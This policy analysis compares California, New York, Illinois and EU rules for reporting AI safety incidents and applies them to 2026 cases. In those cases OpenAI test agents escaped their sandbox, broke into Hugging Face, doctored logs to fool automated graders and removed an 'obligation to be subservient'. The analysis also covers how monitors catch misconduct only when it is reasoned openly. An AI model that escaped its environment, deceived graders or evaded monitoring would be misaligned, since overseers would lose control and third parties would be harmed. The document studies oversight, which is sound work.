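| July 5 | Agents had taken over an internal system | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 19 | Agents were attacking OpenAI's systems | July 22 | August 3 |
| July 20 | Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

A report filed within seventy-two hours of the July 5 discovery would have reached an official by July 8, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A fifteen-day report would have been due a week after the attack ended. For the earlier report to prevent the break-in, an official would have had to recognize its importance, something OpenAI's own responders had failed to do, and then persuade the company to stop a test it had just restarted.

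### Whether the state definition covered the break-in

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that anyone stole or altered a model's weights. The damage was nowhere near the threshold for a catastrophic risk. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt.

The remaining part of the definition is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed this part in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, days after the disclosure, and concluded that reporting was arguably not required. OpenAI's August report contains facts they didn't have, so each of the five conditions should be reassessed.

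1. **Deceptive techniques.** In July it wasn't known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August report shows that some had. They tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the evaluator wouldn't notice that they had cheated. This condition now appears to be met.
2. **Against the developer.** The agents were trying to fool the automated graders that score the test, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool its human reviewers. A grader is OpenAI's own tool, so deceiving it probably counts as deceiving OpenAI, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.
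3. **To subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls, but mostly by exploiting flaws in software, which isn't obviously deception. The tampering with logs was deceptive, but its purpose was to get credit for an answer. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw. The law may not require the deception to succeed, since it covers techniques used "to subvert" controls.
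4. **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think that this condition was arguably met, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled setting and not an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which exempts only tests meant to produce the deception itself.
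5. **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and was far removed from a mass-casualty event. The best counterargument comes from OpenAI, whose report describes the abilities the agents displayed as "a critical shift in the security landscape". But the law asks whether the deception was carried out in a manner that demonstrates the increased risk, and doctoring a log to pass a test demonstrates much less than the hacking did.

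The August findings make the case for a duty to report stronger than it was in July, but a company's lawyers could probably still advise in good faith against filing. Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition has the order wrong, because often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows greater risk, without information that a report is supposed to provide.

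At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI published its findings about tampered logs sixteen days later. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

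The main critics of that outcome blame the law more than how officials read it. Senator Wiener believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. In November the state sued OpenAI over the break-in, but Xinhua's report describes only claims under other laws. If the Attorney General had thought OpenAI unlawfully failed to report the break-in, a claim under SB 53 would have been an obvious one to add.

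### The European rules

The European rules come closer to covering the break-in. The Code of Practice allows five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, so if OpenAI learned on July 20 that its models were involved, its report was due on July 25. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in because the Code required it.

The AI Act itself is less clear. Unauthorized access to a handful of datasets may not amount to serious harm to property, although it might infringe data protection obligations if the datasets contained personal information. It is also unsettled whether the act applies to a model that was never released. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which weakens the argument that the act doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that the prototype carried out most of the break-in, and that the version of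 GPT-5.6 Sol under test wasn't the one it sold.

The Code might even have required a report on the breach of July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own systems. That report would have been due on July 10, the day before the first compromise at Hugging Face. But a company probably would not consider an attack by its own test agents on its own server a "serious" breach, especially when it caused little more than an outage.

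### What happened without a duty to report

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in quickly, though it probably had no legal duty to do so in California. It informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public the next day. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's SB 53 would have given OpenAI fifteen days, until early August, so a duty to report would not have led to an earlier notice.

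This speed may not be typical. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could expect its role to become public. OpenAI was slower to disclose incidents that nobody outside was investigating. It told the software's maker about the July 5 takeover within a day, but gave the public a full account only in August. It was also slow to confirm the hijacking of the German wiki.

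On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first disclosures under a new framework that OpenAI adopted voluntarily (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had published only 27.

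OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. It invited METR and Redwood Research to study how the models had behaved, but only between June 26 and July 13. That period excluded the first escapes in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the public knows about both mainly from OpenAI. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

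A report under SB 53 would have filled few of these gaps, and the law would not have required it to mention the three missed warnings. The technical report that OpenAI published voluntarily, thirty-six days after its first disclosure, is far more informative than anything the state could have required. The lack of a legal duty to report probably mattered more for the incidents that OpenAI didn't choose to publish, but most of those would presumably have fallen outside the legal definition too.

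State attorneys general used other powers to get information. On August 3, fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. Alabama then subpoenaed the company under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance.

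These powers go further than SB 53 in some respects. Investigators can subpoena documents, which Cal OES cannot do, and a court can order a company to change how it tests its models. The investigation revealed the figure of 80 incidents, which had not appeared in any incident report. But the process was slow. Almost four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the lawsuit, and the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

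The fines would probably be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its main company. The total would be about $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, though it might count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The court orders California has requested would matter more for future tests.

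### Anthropic, Google and Meta

In July, KQED pointed out that other developers' silence didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Within two months, Google and Meta had both confirmed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic published the first of its four cases on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the last on September 9. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led other companies to search their old test records or publish what they already knew.

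In Anthropic's cases, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people might have downloaded it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

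These cases therefore fit the state definition less closely than OpenAI's, even though a reckless model can harm the company it attacks as badly as a deceitful one can.

Less is known about the Meta and Google cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). None of the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta models triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That article appeared in August, before Google's case became public, but nothing reported about Google's case suggests that it triggered the law.

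| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: first known escapes to the internet | May 26 | About May 26, by one team | By August 26 |
| OpenAI: takeover of an internal system | June 26–July 4 | July 5, after an alert on June 27 | By August 26 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 21 |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Unclear | September 5 |
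| OpenAI: two incidents rated "critical" | Unclear | Months afterward | By October 16 |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | Unclear | Unclear | July 30–September 9 |
| Meta: one company | Unclear | Unclear | August |
| Google: three companies | Unclear | Unclear | September |

### How long detection took

According to OpenAI's log, agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert eight days and seven hours later, and the company found the link to Hugging Face the next day, about nine days after the first extraction. If OpenAI had then used the full fifteen days allowed for reporting, the state would have received a report twenty-four days after the first extraction. Under a seventy-two-hour rule, the total would have been twelve days.

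The internal takeover went undiscovered for a similar time, about nine days, from the agents' first administrator access on June 26 until July 5. A tool had flagged suspicious activity within about a day, but the people who saw the evidence drew the wrong conclusion, so better sensors alone would not have helped.

Some lags were much longer. Two of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October were rated "critical", but the company didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The published timing of the break-ins at the other three companies is too uncertain to estimate the lags.

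Future lags may be shorter than these. After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of AI systems that check its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It aims to notify staff within thirty minutes of a concerning finding, and expects teams to pause the activity if they can't rule it a false alarm within another thirty minutes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face.

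That last estimate probably overstates the monitors' ability, because OpenAI improved them after learning what the agents had done. They may be worse at catching behavior that nobody has seen before. They also rely on models reasoning openly about their misconduct. These agents' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts at deception, and a model that planned less openly would be harder to catch.

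### How often the trigger was met

None of the break-ins is publicly known to have met the definition of a reportable incident. Cal OES has said that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, The Next Web reported the same of the Anthropic and Meta cases, and nobody has identified a qualifying event among the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators. These included the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorization, so the definition excluded more than trivial events.

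The count could be wrong, since reports to Cal OES are confidential and a developer may have filed one without announcing it. Most of OpenAI's incidents are also unpublished, and some may have involved deception. One of the six it disclosed in September might qualify. According to Forlini, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", which sounds closer to subverting a developer's controls than breaking into another company does. The incident would also have to meet the conditions on deception and increased risk. California's first yearly summary may show whether any developer thought one of its incidents qualified.

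## A capability jump with no accident: what has to be reported

The agents in the 2026 break-ins drew attention because they attacked somebody, but a fast takeoff could begin with a model that does exactly what its developer wants.

Suppose a large frontier developer in California, with staff in New York and customers in Illinois and the EU, starts using a new model internally in April 2027. On May 3 its managers review the first month's results and find that AI progress inside the company is running at five times the ordinary pace. The model hasn't hidden anything, left the systems the company put it on or harmed anyone. The company hasn't decided when to release it.

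### Why no deadline starts

The model fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws. Nobody has stolen or altered its weights, no catastrophic risk has materialized, the company still controls it, and it hasn't deceived its developer. An increase in risk doesn't start a deadline by itself. A company that improves its models five times as fast will probably reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which could amount to "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the state laws use that phrase only as a condition attached to deception. The 24-hour rule and the reasonable belief standard in New York and Illinois don't apply either, since both require an incident.

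In the EU, a serious incident requires harm, and the Code of Practice's five-day window requires a cybersecurity breach. The case has neither.

IFP, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion about automated AI research in general. Its report lists information that would help outsiders follow the trend, such as how much work a company delegates to AI and how far its internal models are ahead of its public models. Companies disclose most of this voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would make a finding like the one on May 3 reportable, but it isn't law.

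### Reports that don't depend on an incident

Officials could still learn about the speed-up through reports that companies must file for other reasons. The last column assumes that the company sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter and releases the model on September 1.

| Channel | Trigger | Time allowed | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State summaries of internal-use risk | The calendar | Three months, or the developer's own schedule | June 30 |
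| Published safety framework, SB 53 | A material change to the framework | 30 days | None, if the framework stays the same |
| Transparency report, SB 53 | Release to third parties | By the day of release | September 1 |
| EU notification | Training that will exceed 10^25 operations | Two weeks | Probably before training began |
| First model report, EU Code | Release on the EU market | By the day of release | September 1 |
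| Updated model report, EU Code | A material change, or six months | A "reasonable" time, then five business days | June 21, if the duty applies and the update takes six weeks |

The state summaries come closest to covering the case, because they concern internal use and aren't tied to a release. On June 30 the finding would be 58 days old, and the company would have made more than nine months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace since then. If the finding had come on July 1, Cal OES might not have heard about it until September 30, after about fifteen months' worth of progress.

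Even then, the summary might not mention the speed-up in research. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", and its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or evading control, but not faster research. A careful company would probably include the speed-up anyway, because it brings forward the date when a model could do those things. A company that had tested its model only for weapons and hacking could leave it out. The omission might break SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and in good faith.

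SB 53 requires a developer to summarize "any" assessment of internal use, but it doesn't fix how often the developer must assess its models. A company that last assessed internal use in February might therefore have nothing new to summarize in June. The company must follow its own published framework, which has to cover risks from internal use, but it decides how often the framework calls for an assessment.

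The developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and the text doesn't require Cal OES to agree. The text mentions "written updates, as appropriate", which could mean new information between summaries or only notice that the schedule has changed. If it means new information, a fivefold speed-up would be a good reason to send an update.

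A developer's published framework is a slower source of information. Developers must review it at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company loosened its framework on May 10 so that it could keep using the model, it would have until June 9 to publish the change. If the framework already allowed such use, the company would not have to change it.

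SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count. So a model that the company uses only to build its successor would never need a report. When a large developer does have to publish one, it must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, but the law doesn't specifically require it to say how much the model speeds up research.

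### What Europe would hear

The EU notification can come before a model is trained. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to notify after its model meets the systemic-risk condition, or after it becomes known that it will. Under the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate its computing power before the large pre-training run starts and notify then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations.

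The notice contains little, however. The provider estimates the computing power to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. It would send information about capabilities mainly if it wanted to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider notifies the Commission only once per model, and the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after that first large training run as part of the same model. An improvement during later training, such as reinforcement learning, would therefore not require a second notice. A company that never intended to sell the model in Europe might argue that it did not have to give notice at all.

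The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires more. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. The report covers how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. It must also describe changes in the wider risk landscape, such as new architectures that greatly improve efficiency. A company that reported all this fully would have to reveal a good deal about automated research.

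A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include a material change in capabilities, near misses, and any condition the signatory said would undermine its case. A signatory could name a large research speed-up as one of those conditions. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update every six months, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed, the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or it will release a more capable model within a month.

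Whether the May 3 finding requires an update may depend on how the company built the model. If the company further trained a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission would treat the two as one model whose capabilities had changed, and the company would probably have to update the existing report even though customers couldn't use the new version. If the company started a fresh pre-training run, the result would be a new model with no report to update until release.

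Where the duty applies, the update is due within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. The AI Office gets access within five business days after the company confirms the update. Before a release, a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report. If AI progress is five times faster than normal, the 49 days between May 3 and June 21 contain eight months of normal progress, even though six weeks to reassess a model seems reasonable by ordinary standards.

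Signatories to the Code must estimate in their framework documents when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The American framework documents lack this estimate. Signatories must also reassess the framework if a material change in how they develop models could make the risks unacceptable. The AI Office might therefore receive a forecast of a jump before it happened, if the company had defined a tier for automated research.

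### Employees who speak up

An employee doesn't have to wait for the company to decide anything. A safety engineer who saw the results on May 3 could call California's Attorney General that afternoon, eight weeks before the summary was due.

Like Illinois's act, SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, whom it calls "covered employees". Their employer can't retaliate if they inform the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. As in Illinois, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

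The engineer might struggle to meet the standard for danger, which would require arguing that the speed-up could lead to a catastrophe that fits the legal definition. "Our models will soon be much more capable" is probably not specific enough. It would be easier to report that the company had violated its own framework. If the framework called for a safety review before extensive internal use and the company skipped it, that would violate SB 53. LawAI reads California's older whistleblower law as protecting any employee who reports such a violation to a government agency, whether or not the employee is "covered".

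LawAI considers the protections a real improvement but finds several gaps:

- The meaning of "covered employee" is unclear. It might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team.
- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, though developers often hire contractors to test models.
- An employee who goes to the public has no explicit protection, even if the danger is imminent.
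- SB 53 doesn't guarantee confidentiality to an employee who reports to the Attorney General.
- The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must update the person who raised a concern every month and tell officers and directors about disclosures at least once a quarter. These updates would be more than frequent enough in an ordinary company, but a takeoff could be well advanced by the second monthly update.

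The European standard is broader in its wording. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. That would include contractors, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. But the Code gives this as an example of good practice, not as a separate commitment.

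### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers agree on little else about the dismissals.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what they shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

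The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak, the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three fear that how the company has talked about the dismissals will discourage staff from disagreeing openly.

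Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still pass on something the company hasn't cleared, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell how true each account is. Representative Greg Casar said it looked like OpenAI was firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency from the company.

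Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect sharing information with a private safety group and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether the firings were right.

This matters for a takeoff because private evaluators such as METR have supplied much of the public evidence about research speed-ups, partly from interviews with AI company staff. Employees who have seen people at a competitor lose their jobs may tell an evaluator less, even when their own employer has approved the conversation. The three would have been in a better position if they had given the same information to the Attorney General, but only if it revealed a violation or a sufficiently specific danger.

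Some insiders resign before speaking out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control, and was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Someone who has left can speak without fear of dismissal but no longer sees new results, so their knowledge would go out of date quickly in a takeoff.

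### What stays unreported

Four kinds of information can stay inside a company for months, or permanently.

**Capability gains.** No law in force sets a deadline for reporting a gain in capability, and the routine reports may omit it.

The state laws don't cover near misses unless they involve a specific kind of deception. Under the Code, near misses can be grounds for updating a model report, but the company judges whether they undermine its safety case, and there is no fixed deadline for the update.

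The state laws exempt tests designed to elicit deception, so a model could deceive its evaluators in every such test without creating a duty to report an incident. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring the model report at release to include all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples from each evaluation, and any individual run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

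SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. Smaller frontier developers don't have to submit the internal-use summaries. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI qualified as large. More companies have probably passed the 10^26 threshold since then, though developers don't always publish how much computing power they use.

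A software intelligence explosion would widen this last gap. In the middle case from Forethought's model, software efficiency doubles about eleven times in four months, a roughly 2,000-fold gain. If all of that gain went into reducing training compute, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 5 × 10^22, far below both the American and European thresholds. The leading company would more likely use the gain to train a better model and stay above the thresholds. A smaller company that learned the same methods could match the frontier models of a few months earlier without having to report incidents in any of the three states. The Commission has more room to respond, because it can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, and it can add capability benchmarks to the compute threshold.

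### The case for keeping some of it private

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason. A company that has found a way to speed up its research fivefold would not want competitors to know how. But the size of a speed-up reveals much less than the method, and IFP thinks most general technical measurements are already familiar to leading companies in the United States and China, with an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs. IFP would prefer that companies share these measurements voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for information about managing risk. The trade-secret argument is weaker against a confidential report to an agency, because competitors wouldn't see it.

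Security is a better reason for caution. If news got out that one company was far ahead, foreign intelligence services would know whose weights to steal, and competitors might cut corners to catch up. A short confidential notice would reveal less than a detailed file, but a state office would still have to keep it secret. Nobody knows how well Cal OES would protect it from a determined foreign government.

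Another objection is that companies improve their models constantly, and measurements of the effect on research are unreliable. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic fell on both sides of 2 depending on the method, so a duty to report any speed-up above 2 would have led to arguments about statistics. A fivefold speed-up would be harder to dispute, so the objection is weaker against a high threshold, though a high threshold would give less warning.

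The most difficult objection is that a duty to report findings could discourage companies from looking for them. If companies had to report every case of deception in a test, they might run fewer tests, or easier ones. This makes California's exemption for such tests sensible, even though it hides useful evidence. The objection is less convincing for research speed, because a company has commercial reasons to know whether its AI systems are making its researchers faster, although it might still avoid putting a single number in writing. Requiring a report on a fixed date would weaken the incentive to avoid doing so, but only if the company had to state the pace of its research whether or not it had done a formal assessment.

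## Proposals to report earlier or faster

Lawmakers and researchers proposed many changes to the reporting rules during 2026, and the Hugging Face break-in in July made reporting a more urgent issue. Some proposals would require companies to report things they can now keep to themselves. Others would give companies less time to report. The most ambitious would let officials act on what they learn, or would make companies wait before putting a new model to use.

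Shortening the reporting window alone would change nothing in the example of the fivefold research speed-up, because the speed-up does not start a deadline. If the reporting requirement also covered speed-ups like this, an official would find out, but officials in the American states could do little with the information.

### Reporting an ability

The federal AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would cover models that companies use only internally. According to the text IFP quotes, a report would be due on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and engineering, even if no accident has happened.

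"Unprompted" is the strangest term. The model in the example did AI research because its developers told it to, so on a literal reading it was prompted and the company would have nothing to report. The drafters may instead have meant to exclude abilities that a model shows only when testers specially coax it. That reading fits the bill's purpose much better, since hardly any company runs its research models without instructions.

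"Materially" needs a numerical threshold, or at least a set method of measurement. METR's figures for the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the method, so a company could choose the method that suited it. If a 1.7-fold speed-up counts as material, Anthropic would probably owe a report on the day the law took effect, and officials would learn roughly what METR has already published.

"Demonstrated the ability" describes a model rather than an event, so each new internal model might need its own report. In a takeoff this could be the most valuable feature of the bill. Officials would receive notices more often as new models arrived faster, and could infer the pace of development from the timing even if the notices contained little information.

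The company would make the first judgment on all of this, because nobody else has the data. Other measures might leave it less room for judgment. IFP suggests several, including how a company divides its computing power between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people, and how often a person reviews each type of task. Computing power is easy to log and hard to dispute. But it measures what a company puts into automated research, so it could miss a model that speeds up research a great deal with little computing power because it has unusually good judgment about which experiments to run.

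IFP wants such measurements to stay voluntary, but it thinks the June bill would be effective in getting reports on internal models to the government. These views are consistent if the ability to automate research counts as a risk and details about the speed of research count as ordinary science. In practice, a company could hardly report that ability without estimating how fast its research is going.

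### Reporting what outsiders don't know

In their analysis of the Hugging Face case, Arnold and Llerena propose a more general trigger, based on which information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest this could be information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report but would no longer be necessary.

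The Hugging Face break-in meets all three tests. OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that its agents had taken over an internal system probably would too, because it was a security failure whatever its significance. The fivefold research speed-up would count if it surprised people. If outsiders had already guessed that progress was that fast, a company might argue that the finding was not unexpected, although an official would still want to know about it.

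A trigger based on surprise is difficult to apply because the company would have to judge what outsiders believe, and its own engineers, who have watched the trend for months, may be the least likely to find a result remarkable. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency a narrow power to write and revise the list of reportable events. They argue that the list should change over time because an event that everyone understands is less worth reporting.

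This division of labor seems sensible, since the agency would decide in advance which kinds of event count and the company would decide only whether one had occurred. New York's office could already do some of this, but Cal OES and the Illinois agencies have no comparable power. Whether to give an agency this power matters more in Congress, because a federal law is hard to correct. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that changing a federal law can take years even when people generally agree an update is needed, and recommends letting an agency adjust which incidents developers must report.

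Arnold and Llerena also favor reports on a fixed schedule, with minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies can't skip them or do them badly. California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk follow a fixed schedule but have no such minimum requirements.

### How fast a report should be

The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would give developers seventy-two hours to report a critical safety incident and require them to say whether it involved internal use. Starting January 1, New York and Illinois will require reports within seventy-two hours, so the federal deadline would do little to speed up reporting by companies that operate there. The bill would mainly keep the federal government, which handles national security, better informed. Developers would periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic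 risk from internal use. The bill uses the states' term for an incident, and if it also adopts their definition, the break-ins of 2026 would still not count.

According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), California's November recommendations would give companies forty-eight hours instead of fifteen days to report most incidents, and would still give them twenty-four hours for "imminent catastrophic risks". SB 53 applies the twenty-four-hour deadline when even one person is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a new statute kept the present legal meaning of "catastrophic", the emergency rule would become much narrower, which is presumably not the intention.

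In the invented case of the falsified logs, a forty-eight-hour window would have saved thirteen of the fifty-four days.

Arnold and Llerena think most events need less haste. A small number of severe incidents call for an immediate response from law enforcement, but many others, such as the Hugging Face break-in, could have more relaxed deadlines so that engineers can fix the problem first. Where a quick report would get in the way, the law could require a simple notice that something has happened, with the full account due once the company has resolved the incident or an official requests it.

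OpenAI roughly followed this pattern voluntarily, publishing a short statement in July and a technical report in August. The attack had ended before the company discovered it, so a few days' difference in when it reported would not have protected anyone. If a report is meant to help people learn from an incident, it is worth waiting for a better one.

The argument is weaker for an incident that is still going on or may happen again on the same company's computers. Agents reached the internet from OpenAI's test environment in May and again in July. A relaxed deadline for reporting the first event could have fallen after the second. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which minor escape will precede a major one, which favors requiring fast notice for a wide range of events, if the notice is short.

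A bare notice also has to contain something an official can use. If Cal OES received ten notices that read only "We are investigating an incident," it could not tell which to handle first. An initial notice might only need to state whether the model is still running, whether anyone outside the company is affected, and whether other developers could have the same weakness. An engineer could answer these questions in a few minutes, or report that nobody knows yet, which would also be informative.

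### Nuclear plants and cybersecurity

Other industries already work with much shorter deadlines. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, staff at American nuclear power plants must be able to assess and declare an emergency within fifteen minutes of receiving indications that a reading has crossed a preset limit, and to notify state and local authorities within another fifteen minutes. They must then notify the commission immediately afterward, and no later than one hour after the declaration.

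Cybersecurity rules are slower and require reports in stages. The EU's NIS2 directive covers important companies in sectors such as energy, transport and health. A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, covers critical infrastructure, but its deadlines bind companies only once the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, finalizes a rule.

| Regime | Count starts | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, declared emergency | Reading crosses a preset limit | 15 minutes to declare, then 15 minutes to tell state and local authorities; the commission within 1 hour of declaring | Updates as conditions change |
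| US nuclear plants, lesser events | Occurrence of the event | 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event | For many events, a written report within 60 days |
| NIS2, significant incident | Company becomes aware | Early warning within 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that |
| CIRCIA, covered incident | Reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours | Updates when substantial new information appears |
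| CIRCIA, ransom payment | Payment | 24 hours | Updates when substantial new information appears |

The nuclear deadlines work because the plant and the authorities made most of the decisions beforehand. Each plant has a list of emergency action levels, such as a radiation reading or the loss of a cooling system, which it has agreed on with state and local governments and the commission has approved. Each level corresponds to one of four emergency classes, from an unusual event up to a general emergency, and each class has its own response. Operators can therefore tell whether they have an emergency without asking a lawyer, and the person who takes their call knows what to do from the name of the class.

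The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffs an operations center around the clock and can require a plant to keep a phone line open to it for as long as an event lasts. Local officials have sirens and evacuation plans, and they practice using them with the plants every two years. Hearing about an emergency within fifteen minutes would be much less useful to a county without those sirens and plans.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took nearly three hours to declare an emergency, partly because they misinterpreted their instrument readings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote its emergency rules after the accident.

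Cybersecurity reports are useful because attackers reuse their methods, so a national response team that hears about a new attack in the morning can warn other companies by the afternoon. NIS2 requires the authority to answer an early warning, where possible within twenty-four hours, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on what to do. A company has more reason to report quickly if it gets help in return. CIRCIA requires CISA to share incident reports with the relevant federal agencies within twenty-four hours, and lets it subpoena a company that ignores its questions.

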